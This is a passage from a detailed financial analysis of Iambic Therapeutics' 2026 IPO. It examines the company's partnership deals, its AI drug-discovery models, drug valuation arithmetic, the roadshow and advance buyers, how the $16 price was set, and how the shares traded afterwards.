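Takeda's agreement became known as a $1.7 billion alliance. Totals like this include every payment the partner could owe if all the drugs succeed and sell well. Little of that money may come at the start. In the same week as Iambic's IPO, AstraZeneca agreed to pay the AI company insitro $40 million upfront and up to $1.46 billion in milestones, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026). Only the upfront payment is certain, and it is less than 3% of the total. At the same proportion, Takeda's upfront payment would be about $45 million.

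The rest is worth little today. If insitro had a 5% chance of earning the whole $1.46 billion in ten years, an investor who wants a 12% annual return would value that chance at about $24 million, less than the upfront payment. This is only a rough guide, because real milestones are spread out and some of the early ones are fairly likely to be paid. But 5% is a generous estimate for a project that still has to find its target.

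Large totals suit both sides because they make the smaller company look valuable, and the larger one will owe most of the money only if it has a successful drug to fund the payments.

Three other agreements show how varied the word "partnership" can be:

- Lundbeck, a Danish company that specialises in brain diseases, began a migraine project with Iambic in September 2024, according to BioWorld's *Iambic Therapeutics Inc*.
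- Revolution Medicines, a cancer company, gives Iambic access to its own research data and gets to use one of Iambic's models in return, as Iambic explains. The data could be worth more to Iambic than a modest fee, because it can't buy them elsewhere.
- Jazz has agreed to a joint study of IAM1363 with zanidatamab, its antibody against HER2, in patients whose breast cancer has returned after Enhertu. It also has an agreement with Iambic on drug supply. This saves money on a trial but says little about the AI, since Jazz is interested in a drug that already exists.

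Income from partners is also uneven, and the accounts can make it look smoother than it is. Companies usually record an upfront payment as revenue gradually, while they do the promised research. Iambic can therefore report revenue in a year when it received little cash, or receive a large payment and report little of it as revenue that year. Cash received is a better guide to whether the partnerships cover their costs than reported revenue, and a much better one than the announced deal totals.

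The deals still count as evidence for the platform. AbbVie and Takeda have scientists who can test the software on compounds with unpublished results, which outside investors can't do. Such companies also sign many similar deals and can withstand most of them failing, so signing one shows that they thought the technology was worth trying. A second deal with the same company, or a partner taking a molecule from Iambic into trials, would be stronger evidence.

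### Enchant and NeuralPLexer

NeuralPLexer, one of Iambic's two main models, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a small molecule attached. Chemists use such predictions to see whether a molecule fits its target and how they might change it to fit better. Many proteins change shape when something binds to them, and Iambic's founders built the model to predict this as well.

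Enchant, the more ambitious of the two, predicts how a molecule will behave in the laboratory and the body, such as how quickly the body will clear it from the blood. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network that chatbots use, trained on several kinds of data at once. The third version, released in September 2026, has 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on data on more than 6,000 molecular properties.

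Researchers have measured millions of compounds in test tubes but have given only a few thousand to people, too few to train a large model. Iambic therefore trains Enchant on the laboratory data, hoping it will learn patterns that also improve its predictions about patients.

The models work with an automated laboratory. Chemists set a goal, such as a molecule that blocks HER2, spares EGFR and enters the brain. The models rank candidates, the laboratory makes and tests the top-ranked ones, and the results go back into the models before the next round. Iambic says it took IAM1363 from the start of the project into trials in under two years. Three to five years is more usual, so this is fast even if the company started counting late.

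Iambic's founders and their co-authors published the first version of NeuralPLexer in a scientific journal in 2024 and released the code. Researchers at the University of Missouri included it in a public comparison of similar models and found that even the leading ones struggled when a molecule bound in a way unlike the examples in their training data. That limitation matters for a company that wants to find new kinds of drugs. Iambic has since built newer versions, which outsiders can't examine as freely.

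NeuralPLexer also has free competitors. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and Recursion released in 2025, predicts both the structure and how tightly the molecule binds. Structure prediction alone is therefore unlikely to give Iambic much of an advantage for long.

Enchant is harder to judge because most of the evidence comes from Iambic. Iambic (2025) said that the second version predicted a drug's clearance in living subjects better than laboratory experiments did "in some cases". If that holds in general, chemists could skip some experiments and choose better molecules to make. The experiments may have been better in many other cases, though, and Iambic chose the comparisons. AbbVie praised the third version's "industry-leading prediction accuracy", but it did so in the announcement of its own deal.

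Iambic's largest claim is that Enchant can predict clinical results. Outsiders could check this without seeing the code if Iambic published predictions for a few dozen drugs that other companies are about to test in Phase 2. Two or three years later, the trial results would show whether the model's predictions were more accurate than ones based on the industry's average success rate.

### How far the money goes

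If Iambic paid its underwriters the usual 7%, it kept about $139.5 million of the $150 million. It planned to spend $125 million on the three drugs and the platform, which leaves around $14 million for other expenses such as legal costs and administration. The company could also draw on what remained of its private funding.

The $75 million is enough to learn whether IAM1363 deserves a large trial, but probably not to bring it to market. A targeted drug that wins early approval can cost far less than the average of about $670 million, but $75 million would still be very low. Iambic will probably need more money from new shares, a licence or partners.

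### Which AI claims would matter most

Analysts value an untested drug by its risk-adjusted present value. They estimate what the drug would be worth if regulators approved it, reduce that for the years of waiting, and multiply by the chance of approval:

value today = chance of approval × value at approval ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

A hypothetical drug would be worth $5 billion if approved in seven years. For investors who want a return of 12% a year, that is worth about $2.26 billion now. If the chance of approval is 5.3%, the drug is worth about $120 million before subtracting trial costs. This example is not a forecast for IAM1363.

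The 5.3% comes from a 2021 study by the trade group BIO, which used trials from 2011 to 2020 to estimate the share of cancer drugs entering Phase 1 that would win approval. The estimate still seems about right. BIO's figure for all diseases was 7.9%, and the data company Norstella later calculated 6.7% for 2024. The methods differ, but there is no sign that the odds have improved.

The table shows what happens to the example when one assumption changes.

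| Change | Value today, before trial costs |
|---|---|
| None | $120 million |
| Discovery costs $10 million less | $130 million |
| Approval comes two years sooner | $150 million |
| The drug is better and worth $7.5 billion on approval | $180 million |
| The chance of approval doubles to 10.6% | $240 million |

AI companies talk most about speed, and saving two years does make a drug more valuable. The example understates the gain in one respect, because a drug that reaches the market sooner has more years of sales before its patents expire. But raising the chance of approval from 5.3% to about 6.7% would add as much value as saving two years. IAM1363 has already been discovered, so any time AI saved at that stage adds nothing further to the drug's value, although it may help investors judge Iambic's next drugs.

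Cheaper discovery matters least because it can add no more value than the money it saves, unless a company uses the savings to start many more projects.

A better molecule is a more convincing source of value for Iambic. If IAM1363 causes less diarrhoea than its rivals and works better in the brain, doctors will prescribe it more and patients will stay on it longer. Molecule-design software can also plausibly deliver this kind of improvement, and Iambic's trial can test for it within a few years.

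The most financially important claim is that AI raises a drug's chance of success. Enchant's predictions about clearance help only a little with this. Poor absorption and rapid clearance were a leading cause of failure in trials around 1990, but chemists have since learned to screen out most drugs with these problems. Drugs now fail mainly because they are too harmful or don't help patients enough. A model would have to predict those outcomes to double the chance of success, and Iambic has not yet shown publicly that Enchant can.

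IAM1363 may well have better odds than 5.3%, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In BIO's study, about half of cancer drugs got past Phase 1, and those drugs had a nearly 11% chance of approval. Across all diseases, trials that selected patients by a biological marker, as Iambic does with HER2, led to approval about 16% of the time. At 16%, the hypothetical drug would be worth about $360 million. A buyer who accepted those odds could justify paying three times as much as at 5.3%, without assuming that Iambic's software had improved the drug's chances.

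## The roadshow and the investors who offered to buy in advance

Iambic's managers could meet several dozen funds during the five-day roadshow, but a fund that had never heard of the company would hardly have had time to study its chemistry, trial and competitors. Many buyers had probably done most of that work earlier. The prospectus listed two existing shareholders, ARK Investment Management and Duquesne Family Office, as possible buyers of up to $60 million of the shares.

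### Meetings before the roadshow

In December 2025 Iambic announced that Miller and Manby would speak at J.P. Morgan's healthcare conference in San Francisco on 13 January. It announced nine more investor events between March and June 2026. Banks run these conferences to introduce companies to fund managers and to win the companies' business. J.P. Morgan, Jefferies, BofA and Citi, the four banks that later led the IPO, hosted six of the ten events.

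Two of the ten were technology events, Citi's AI summit in April and BofA's technology conference in June. Most companies with a cancer drug in Phase 1 stick to healthcare conferences. Iambic evidently also hoped to attract technology investors, who are used to investing in software companies and may know little about HER2.

Since 2019, US rules have also let any company talk privately with large institutional investors about a possible IPO before it files publicly, which bankers call testing the waters. Iambic has not disclosed whether it did this, but a company that plans only five trading days of meetings usually already has a fair idea of who will buy.

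### The pitch

Iambic changed its emphasis to suit the audience. At J.P. Morgan's conference, it gave healthcare investors a list of highlights that began with evidence that IAM1363 acted against tumours. In May, when CNBC put Iambic on its annual list of 50 disruptive private companies, Miller talked mostly about technology. He said the company "is proving that better technology leads to better medicines" and that "molecular superintelligence" would transform drug discovery. His speaker biography for the BIO convention in June described Iambic as "disrupting the therapeutics landscape".

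According to Wu, Iambic claimed in its IPO filings that its approach has the potential to "disrupt legacy drug discovery paradigms".

The hedge makes legal sense because investors who buy in an IPO can sue the company over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that it meant to mislead them. Listed companies have some legal protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but that protection doesn't cover IPOs. Lawyers therefore go through a prospectus line by line and tend to change "is disrupting" to "has the potential to disrupt", so the cautious version is a better guide to what Iambic thought it could defend.

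The May announcement contains claims that would be hard to defend. "Proving" is too strong for five partial responses in a trial without a comparison group. Iambic also said it took IAM1363 into trials in two years, "about one-third industry standard time". That implies a standard of about six years, which is longer than usual.

A fund manager who had followed Iambic through the spring would have heard stronger claims than those in the prospectus, the document for which the company was legally answerable. This is not unusual, since most biotechs describe themselves more boldly in press releases than in prospectuses.

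Outside commentators gave their own reasons why investors might buy. Wu points to the hope that AI will raise a drug's chance of success as well as speed up the work. Nexithon Technologies argues that the possible gains are enormous and that pharmaceutical partners carry part of the cost. The point about cost is weak for this IPO because partners mainly pay for research on their own projects. Half of the new money was for IAM1363, a drug Iambic still owned, so shareholders would bear most of the loss if it failed.

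Michael Secora, Iambic's chief financial officer, was responsible for the financial side of the pitch. He had previously run finance and investor relations at Recursion, whose shares fell. When he moved to Iambic in January 2025, Iambic credited him with helping Recursion to raise more than $1.3 billion from private and public investors. His time at Recursion would have taught him which questions investors ask an AI drug company after a disappointment. A sceptic could reply that his experience shows how well such companies can raise money, which does not mean their shareholders will profit.

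### Miller's account

On 16 October, the day the sale was due to close, Bell published his interview with Miller about the roadshow and AI's role in drug development. Bell opened it with the losses at Exscientia and Recursion and wrote that Iambic "believes it will chart a different course".

Miller had given one reason for that belief in September, when Iambic announced its deal with AbbVie. He called Iambic a leader among AI drug discovery companies, "supported by early clinical data", pharmaphorum reported. Exscientia, by contrast, had no evidence that its drugs helped patients when it went public. Iambic's position is closer to Recursion's in 2024, when the early signs for REC-994 were encouraging, before they faded with longer follow-up. Early clinical data make a company easier to value, but they also give investors specific expectations that later results may not meet.

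Miller, the chief executive, was in the roadshow meetings and knows what fund managers asked, but his account is hard to check because few others who know will talk about it. The banks keep the order book private, and funds that decide against an IPO rarely explain why in public.

But Miller will probably have to sell more shares within a few years, so he has good reason to describe the first buyers as enthusiastic and well informed. He also heard a skewed sample of opinion, because fund managers who thought AI drug discovery was hopeless could decline the meeting, and those who came had an interest in staying on good terms with the company. By the time the interview appeared, the shares had risen more than 50%, which would make almost any roadshow look good.

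His account is therefore most useful on matters where he has little to gain, such as which questions kept coming up. It is much weaker evidence of how strong demand was, or of whether people bought because of the AI or the drug. Fund managers themselves may not separate the two clearly, since a good opinion of either the software or the trial results will improve their opinion of the other.

### The indications of interest

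On 9 October, pharmaphorum reported that ARK and Duquesne had signalled they might buy about 40% of the offering. At the $16 midpoint, $60 million would buy 3.75 million of the 9,375,000 shares, or 40%. It would buy 43% at $15 and 38% at $17.

The indications were not binding, so the two investors could still buy more than that, less, or nothing. In Hong Kong's stricter version of the practice, "cornerstone" investors sign a binding agreement to buy a set amount at whatever the final price is, and usually promise to hold the shares for six months.

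Even so, a named investor that then didn't buy would annoy the company and the banks, which decide which funds get shares in later IPOs. The statement also helps to sell the rest of the offering. Other funds can see that an existing shareholder wants more shares, and the banks need buyers for only about $90 million of shares instead of $150 million.

ARK, led by Cathie Wood, runs funds that buy companies it expects to benefit from new technology. It was an enthusiastic buyer of earlier AI drug companies, including Recursion and Schrödinger, and its genomics fund lost roughly 80% of its value between February 2021 and the end of 2024. ARK's interest in Iambic therefore partly reflects its long-standing taste for this kind of company. Duquesne manages the fortune of Stanley Druckenmiller, a former hedge fund manager, and has no outside clients. It has less need than ARK to hold shares that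 fit a theme.

Neither is a specialist in young drug companies, although Duquesne has made large healthcare investments. The main backers that Wu and Bell identified were mostly life-science investors, such as Abingworth and Catalio Capital Management, and were not named as advance buyers.

### Why the two investors might have offered

The flattering explanation is that ARK and Duquesne knew the company well and thought $16 was a good price. In 1977 the economists Hayne Leland and David Pyle explained why outsiders can learn something from how much of their own money owners invest. Owners know more about a business than outsiders do and can say anything they like about it, but investing more in it is costly if the business is bad.

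The size of the offer fits this explanation. Shareholders often buy in an IPO just to avoid dilution, and an investor that owns 10% of a company has to buy 10% of the new shares to stay at 10%. Holders of more than 10% have to report their trades, and neither ARK nor Duquesne appears in the reports from the week of the IPO, so together they probably owned less than 20% beforehand. Buying about $30 million of shares at most would have kept their stakes level, and they offered to buy up to twice that amount.

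But existing shareholders can also gain from buying shares that they think are slightly overpriced. For example, a fund that already owns 2 million shares and believes the IPO price is $1 too high would overpay by about $1.9 million if it bought $30 million of stock at $16. If the IPO would otherwise have failed, and the failure would have reduced the value of each share it already owned by $5, the purchase would save it $10 million. Leland and Pyle's argument applies less well to such a buyer, because the buyer is also protecting the shares it already owns.

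Biotech IPOs often had this kind of support in the lean years around 2010 to 2012, when venture funds bought a large part of their own companies' offerings because too few other investors would. The market was much better in October 2026. Pharmaphorum noted that more than 20 biotechs had listed that year, although the pace had slowed in the previous two months. A cautious banker would still have been glad to have 40% of the offering covered in advance.

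The two investors may simply have wanted to be sure of getting shares. An existing shareholder that has agreed to be named in the prospectus has a strong claim to a full allocation, even when the banks cut other orders. IPO shares tend to rise on the first day, so a large allocation is valuable. Shares bought for $60 million at $16 each would have been worth about $92 million at the price of about $24.50 that Bell reported on the Friday.

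That rise, from the $16 at which the banks sold the shares to $24.50, strongly suggests that outside investors were interested in Iambic, even allowing for how few shares were available to trade. But when ARK and Duquesne made their offer, neither they nor Iambic could have known the shares would rise. The indications may well have served as insurance against a weak roadshow, though the company turned out not to need it.

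Waldron (2026), in *Iambic goes public with $150M IPO to accelerate clinical development*, described the sale as "dead on target". That result is less impressive because Iambic had set the target only six days earlier, when it already had tentative buyers for two-fifths of the shares.

### What insiders bought

Directors, senior managers and holders of more than 10% of a company's shares must report their trades to the SEC, normally within two business days. Insidervault's *IAM insider trading*, a page that collects these reports, lists 49 transactions by 12 insiders between 14 and 16 October. Much of this is paperwork, because venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which have extra rights and turn into ordinary shares when an IPO closes. The page also lists some shares twice, under both Catalio and its co-founder Jacob Vogelstein, who sits on Iambic's board.

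Another director, Evan Rachlin, was the only insider with a reported purchase, of $11.5 million in shares. The real buyer may well have been a fund he represents, since few directors spend that much of their own money on one IPO. Insidervault labels the trade "open market", but the SEC uses the same code for purchases in an IPO, and the dates fit an IPO purchase. At $16 a share, $11.5 million would have bought about 719,000 shares.

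If Rachlin did buy in the IPO, and ARK and Duquesne received everything they had asked for, the $150 million would divide like this:

| Buyer | Amount | Share of the offering |
|---|---|---|
| ARK and Duquesne | $60 million | 40% |
| Rachlin | $11.5 million | 8% |
| Everyone else | $78.5 million | 52% |

New investors may have supplied even less than that, because other existing shareholders could have bought without reporting it. Close to half of the money, and possibly more, may have come from investors who had backed Iambic when it was private. As a measure of the stock market's appetite for AI drug discovery, the IPO was probably closer to $75 million than $150 million.

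Catalio held about 4.2 million shares and had Vogelstein on the board, so it probably knew more about the company than ARK or Duquesne did, but it reported no purchase. Miller and the other managers didn't report buying either. This is only weak evidence of doubt. Venture funds aim to sell their holdings eventually, and many have little cash left for a company by the time it goes public. The managers already have much of their wealth tied up in the business.

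The absence of insider sales on Insidervault is even weaker evidence of confidence, because only the company sold shares in the IPO, and lock-up agreements almost always bar insiders at a newly listed company from selling for a time.

These reports do not include ARK's and Duquesne's final purchases, because the rule doesn't apply to outside investors with smaller stakes. But large investment managers must disclose their US shareholdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The first such reports to cover Iambic's time as a listed company are due in mid-February 2027. They will give each manager's total holding on 31 December, without separating shares bought in the IPO from earlier purchases or later trades.

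Those reports should also show which other large funds own Iambic. If most are biotech specialists, that would suggest the cancer drug persuaded them, whereas a majority of technology funds would point more towards the AI.

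## How the $16 price and the $758 million valuation were set

The bookrunners can add up the orders, starting from the highest price limit, to see how many shares investors would buy at each price. The table shows two invented order books for an IPO of Iambic's size, 9.375 million shares.

| Price | Shares ordered at this price, strong book | Shares ordered at this price, weak book |
|---|---|---|
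| $17 | 14 million | 6 million |
| $16 | 42 million | 12 million |
| $15 | 47 million | 20 million |

Selling the shares in the strong book at $17 would raise the most money, since orders at that price cover the offering 1.5 times. Banks are more cautious because those orders, for 14 million shares, may greatly overstate real demand. Funds that expect to receive only part of their order tend to ask for more than they want, and some orders may come from short-term traders. At $16 the banks can choose among many more funds.

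The weak book has too few orders to price the IPO at $17 and barely enough at $16. The banks could reasonably recommend $16 with either book, although the strong one has more than three times as many orders at that price.

### Why investors hold back

In 1989 the economists Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt explained why banks leave some profit for the buyers. Fund managers who have studied a company can help the banks price it. But a fund that admits it would pay more raises its own purchase price, so it does better to understate its interest unless the banks reward it for being honest.

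Suppose, for simplicity, that the price depends on the opinion of one large fund, which has concluded that the shares are worth $18. If it had found problems, they would be worth $14. The fund makes nothing if it tells the truth and the banks charge $18, but if it pretends to have found problems, the banks charge $14 and it makes $400,000 even if they sell it only 100,000 shares. The banks can make honesty equally profitable by selling the fund a million shares at $17.60, so the good news still raises the price, but to 40 cents less than the shares are worth.

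Banks can reduce this cost by allocating fewer shares to funds that seem lukewarm. If such a fund gets only 50,000 shares, pretending to be lukewarm earns it $200,000, and a discount of 20 cents a share on a million shares is enough to match that. The banks can also leave the fund out of later IPOs.

If this argument is right, offer prices should rise only part of the way when demand is strong, so the most popular IPOs should have the largest first-day returns. Kathleen Weiss Hanley found this pattern, which economists call partial adjustment, in a 1993 study of about 1,400 US IPOs from the mid-1980s. Shares priced above the range still rose more on the first day than those of other companies.

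It has lasted. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, groups US IPOs by how the final price compared with the original range.

| Offer price | Share of IPOs, 2020–25 | Average first-day return, 2020–25 | Average first-day return, 1980–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Within the range | 55% | 21% | 12% |
| Above the range | 29% | 51% | 50% |

A few very large first-day gains pull these averages up. In 2025 the average first-day return for all IPOs was 29.3%, but the median was 13.7%. The averages also cover every industry. Life-science companies rose by an average of 15.6% on their first day that year, though Ritter counts only 11 of them.

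Economists disagree about whether the discount pays for information. Tim Loughran and Ritter pointed out in 2002 that offer prices also adjust only partly when the stock market rises during a roadshow. Anyone can look up a market index, so the banks have no reason to compensate funds for that information. Loughran and Ritter suggested that owners who are already richer than they expected don't bargain hard over the price, and that banks like to have underpriced shares to hand out to good clients.

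The few researchers who have seen real order books also disagree. In 2001, Francesca Cornelli and David Goldreich found that a European bank gave more shares to investors whose orders contained useful price limits. In 2004, Tim Jenkinson and Howard Jones found little sign of this in 27 European IPOs, where the bank mainly favoured investors it expected to hold the shares. Both explanations are probably partly right, and under either one a price above the range indicates strong demand.

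### What the midpoint shows

Iambic's $16 price was the midpoint of its range. The number of shares offered didn't change, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) prices IPO at $16, raising $150 million on Nasdaq* (2026).

Parabilis Medicines, another cancer biotech, had enough demand in June 2026 to raise both the price and the number of shares. It had planned to sell 25 million shares at $17 to $19 but sold 33.5 million at $20, according to Renaissance Capital's *Cancer biotech Parabilis Medicines prices further upsized IPO at $20* (2026). It raised $670 million, about 49% more than the $450 million it would have raised by selling the original number of shares at the midpoint of the price range.

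Iambic's unchanged terms suggest that demand was close to what its banks expected when they filed the range. The terms don't show how many orders there were, because the banks could have chosen $16 with either of the order books in the first table. ARK and Duquesne were interested in up to 40% of the offering, and if they bought that much, orders for another 5.6 million shares would have filled it.

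The banks may also have had plenty of orders but chosen not to raise the price, so that a rise after the listing would make Iambic's next share sale easier. The shares gained more than 50% in their first two days of trading, which is much closer to the average first-day return for IPOs priced above their range than to the average for those priced within it. Demand at $16 was therefore probably stronger than a price at the midpoint of the range suggests.

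How a price compares with the range also depends on where the banks set the range. Iambic would have received $150 million at $16 a share whether the banks had marketed the same shares at $13 to $15 or at $17 to $19, but the price would have looked like a success in the first case and a failure in the second.

Banks have reasons to set a low initial price range. They usually aim for a price 10% to 15% below what they think the shares will trade at, to attract buyers to a company with no trading history. Starting low also leaves room to raise the range during the roadshow, which draws attention to the deal, whereas a cut makes investors wonder what problems others have found. But a range that is too low can deny the company a good price, the main benefit of hiring a bank, and a rival bank competing for the job may promise a higher one.

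Much of the pricing therefore happens before the formal orders arrive. Moving from the bottom of Iambic's price range to the top would have raised the company's value by about $95 million. A range $3 lower would have reduced its value at the midpoint by $142 million.

### From a share price to a company's value

A company's market value depends on its number of shares as well as the price of each. BlossomHill Therapeutics, a San Diego cancer company, also sold shares at $16 after proposing a range of $15 to $17, but its market value was $490 million, or $503 million fully diluted, according to Renaissance Capital's *BlossomHill Therapeutics prices upsized IPO at $16, the midpoint of the range* (2026).

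The $758 million figure for Iambic comes from Nexithon Technologies, which drew on the prospectus. Dividing it by the $16 IPO price gives about 47.4 million shares after the IPO. Of these, 9.375 million were new and 38 million already existed. The same share count gives the following valuations across the price range.

| | $15 a share | $16 a share | $17 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value after the IPO | $711 million | $758 million | $805 million |
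| New money | $141 million | $150 million | $159 million |
| Pre-money value | $570 million | $608 million | $646 million |

The valuation of "more than $800 million" that pharmaphorum reported five days before the pricing was based on the top of the price range, so the later figure of $758 million doesn't mean that investors lowered their valuation of Iambic during the roadshow. The two reports support each other, since both fit about 47.4 million shares.

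Neither report says whether that total is basic, meaning shares already issued, or fully diluted, which adds options and similar rights. It is probably basic, because journalists usually multiply the offer price by the number of shares outstanding after the sale. The fully diluted value would then be somewhat higher. BlossomHill's was about 3% above its basic value, and the same gap would put Iambic's at about $778 million. Iambic's gap could easily be larger, because companies differ in how many options they give staff.

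If the underwriters exercised their over-allotment option in full, the market value at $16 would rise to about $781 million. The pre-money value would stay at $608 million, because the increase would be entirely new cash.

### Were the private investors ahead?

The IPO's pre-money value, which excludes the cash raised in the IPO, is the natural figure to compare with the post-money value of an earlier private round. That post-money value includes the money raised in the private round, which the company already held or had spent by the time of the IPO.

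Iambic described its November 2025 round as oversubscribed but didn't announce a valuation. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates valuations from the charters that companies file when they create new shares. Forge's *Iambic Therapeutics IPO* puts Iambic's valuation at $557 million after the November round and $671 million after a smaller round in April 2026. Iambic's notice of the April offering lists $27.8 million of sales to seven investors, out of a possible $50 million. Forge estimates the size of that round at $32.8 million.

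Iambic's pre-money value at the IPO was $608 million, 9% higher than its November valuation. About $33 million of that increase was money from the April round; excluding it, the gain was 3%. The IPO value was 9% lower than April's $671 million. Even a price of $17 would have left it below the April figure, so the banks had apparently accepted a lower valuation before the roadshow began.

The comparison with April is probably too harsh, because the two figures may count different shares. Private valuations normally include employees' options and shares reserved for future staff. A company's charter sets the maximum number of shares it may issue, which can exceed the number it has issued. If the $758 million counts only outstanding shares, it leaves out many that Forge included.

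Forge's estimate of the company's value depends heavily on how many shares it counts. Between November and April, the share price rose 5%, from $3.10 to $3.26, while the estimated value rose 20%, or $114 million. The new shares sold in April account for $33 million of that increase. About $52 million more comes from additional shares in Forge's count that investors didn't buy in that round, probably mostly shares reserved for staff.

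The price per share is a better guide to whether investors made money, but April's $3.26 isn't directly comparable with $16. Companies often combine several shares into one before an IPO to bring the price into the range investors are used to. If every five shares were combined into one, an investor with 5,000 shares at $3.26 would have 1,000 shares at $16.30, worth the same $16,300.

The share counts imply that Iambic merged roughly 4.5 to 5.5 old shares into each new one, turning an estimated 170 to 210 million shares into 38 million. Forge lists about 150 million preferred shares from the private rounds, and up to 56 million other shares and options. Founders and employees must have held some of those 56 million as issued shares, so the total before the consolidation was probably at least 170 million. It could have been as high as 210 million if Iambic had issued nearly all of the 56 million,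 or had sold shares that Forge missed. It is plausible that Forge missed some, because Wu reports $462 million of private funding and Forge's rounds add up to only $395 million.

| Private round | Price per old share | Equivalent price at 4.5 to one | Equivalent price at 5.5 to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $2.48 | $11.16 | $13.64 |
| June 2024 | $2.97 | $13.37 | $16.34 |
| November 2025 | $3.10 | $13.95 | $17.05 |
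| April 2026 | $3.26 | $14.67 | $17.93 |

At the offer price, investors from October 2023 were ahead by 17% to 43% on either assumption, or 5% to 13% a year. That is less than venture funds hope for from a company this risky. Buyers in the two latest rounds had roughly broken even. November buyers were between 15% ahead and 6% behind, and April buyers were between 9% ahead and 11% behind. The April buyers would profit only if the ratio was below about 4.9 to one.

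These gains are modest compared with the growth in Iambic's reported value, which rose by 144% between October 2023 and April 2026. The share price rose by only 31% over the same period, because most of the growth in value came from issuing more shares, many of them sold for cash that Iambic then spent on research.

Private investors' preferred shares were also safer because they carried a liquidation preference, a right to recover the original investment before ordinary shareholders received anything if the company was sold cheaply. According to Forge, investors in the October 2023 round and the three that followed ranked ahead of everyone else and had put in about $324 million. If a buyer had paid $300 million for Iambic, those investors could have claimed all of it, leaving nothing for the founders or the earliest investors.

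That protection normally disappears when preferred shares turn into ordinary ones at an IPO. People who bought at $16 in the IPO never had it, so they paid the same price as the April investors for shares with less protection. The economists Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev found in 2020 that ignoring such differences inflated the reported values of 135 highly valued private companies by an average of 48%. Iambic's preferred shares had fairly ordinary terms, so the effect may have been smaller. Even so, an IPO at the last private price is a better result for the company than it looks. In return for losing their protection, the private investors could sell their shares on the stock market after the lock-up.

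### What was left after subtracting the cash

Even the pre-money value includes the cash that Iambic already had. To find the price that investors put on everything else, an analyst subtracts all the company's cash from its market value and adds any debt. The result is called enterprise value:

enterprise value = market value − cash after the IPO + debt

After a typical underwriting fee, the IPO added about $139.5 million in cash. Subtracting that from the $758 million valuation leaves $618.5 million, but enterprise value also excludes the cash Iambic already had. Iambic had raised about $150 million privately in the year before the IPO but was also paying for a large cancer trial. If it had no debt, its enterprise value would have been about $569 million with $50 million of its private funding left, or about $469 million with $150 million left.

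Investors sometimes pay nothing for a biotech's research. In 2022 more than a hundred listed biotechs were worth less than the cash they held, because investors expected them to spend the money on drugs that would fail. The figure of around $500 million therefore shows that investors had confidence in Iambic's drugs, partnerships, software and staff.

That amount is hard to justify on IAM1363 alone under cautious assumptions. Even with a 16% chance of approval, the hypothetical $5 billion cancer drug was worth only about $360 million before trial costs. Buyers at $16 either valued IAM1363 more highly than this or were paying well over $100 million for the earlier-stage drugs, the partnerships and the AI platform.

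## How the shares traded after the listing

Iambic's shares rose more than 50% in their first two days on Nasdaq, then lost the whole gain within four weeks of listing. Bell reported that they stood at about $24.50 around midday on Friday 16 October, the second day of trading. By Monday 9 November they were at $15.39, slightly below the IPO price (Johansen, 2026, *Iambic Therapeutics (NASDAQ:IAM) Stock Rated Buy in New Coverage at Citigroup*).

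| | Share price | Compared with the offer price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, 14 October | $16.00 | – | $758 million |
| Midday, 16 October | $24.50 | up 53% | $1.16 billion |
| Highest price in the first four weeks | $25.00 | up 56% | $1.18 billion |
| Lowest price in the first four weeks | $9.60 | down 40% | $455 million |
| 9 November | $15.39 | down 4% | $729 million |

The low of $9.60 may be misleading, because a few trades can set a low at which hardly anyone else sold. If it is right, the shares fell 62% from their peak and then rose 60% from the low, all in less than a month. At $9.60, after subtracting the company's likely cash, investors were valuing Iambic's drugs, partnerships and software at roughly $165 million to $265 million. At the offer price, the same calculation gives $469 million to $569 million.

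On 10 November, Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market* reported that only two of October's seven biopharma IPOs, Lycia Therapeutics and City Therapeutics, were "in the black". It measured gains from the start of trading, not from the offer price. A share sold at $16 in the IPO that opened at $22 and then fell to $18 could count as a loser on that measure, even though IPO buyers would still be 12.5% ahead. Iambic's shares were below their offer price too, at $15.39 on 9 November. IPO buyers who had kept their shares had a small loss, and anyone who bought at $24.50 had lost 37%.

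### The money left on the table

Economists call the gap between what a company receives and what its new shares are worth after the first day "money left on the table":

money left on the table = shares sold × (first-day closing price − offer price)

At Friday's midday price of $24.50, the 9.375 million shares were worth $79.7 million more than investors had paid for them. First-day return and money left on the table are normally calculated from the first day's close, which was Thursday's. That close can't have been above the $25 peak, so the return was at most 56% and the money left on the table at most $84.4 million. Both could be a good deal lower if much of the rise came on Friday. If the shares had risen 15.6% on the first day, the average for life-science IPOs in 2025, they would have closed at about $18.50 and Iambic would have left $23 million on the table.

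Even $23 million is more than twice the $10.5 million the underwriters would have earned at the usual 7% fee. The people who owned the company before the IPO bear this cost. At $24.50 a share, Iambic could have raised its $150 million by selling 6.1 million shares, and its earlier owners would have kept 86% of the company instead of 80%.

But Iambic probably couldn't have sold the whole offering at $24.50. The Friday price came from trading in a small number of shares, and the banks would have needed buyers for all 9.375 million at once. By 9 November those shares were worth $5.7 million less than investors had paid for them, so based on that day's price, Iambic hadn't underpriced the offering. If it had charged $24.50, its new shareholders would have been down $85 million within a month, which would have made its next share sale harder.

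Much of the early profit therefore came from other investors rather than from Iambic. A fund that received shares at $16 and sold them on the Friday made $8.50 a share, and the buyer had lost $9.11 a share by 9 November.

### The first ratings and quarterly results

Four analysts had rated the shares by the second week of November, and all recommended buying. Bank of America set a target price of $30 (Jones, 2026, *Iambic Therapeutics (NASDAQ:IAM) Research Coverage Started at Bank of America*), and Citigroup set one of $22. The average target of $27.25 was 77% above the market price.

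Bank of America and Citigroup had both just sold the IPO, and the other two ratings may well have come from the remaining bookrunners, J.P. Morgan and Jefferies. By custom, underwriters' analysts wait 25 days after an IPO before publishing, which explains why the two banks issued their ratings on the same Monday. Daniel Bradley, Bradford Jordan and Ritter found that analysts began covering 76% of the companies that went public from 1996 to 2000 as soon as the wait ended, almost always with a favourable rating. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found in 1999 that shares recommended by their underwriters' analysts did worse afterwards than shares recommended by other analysts.

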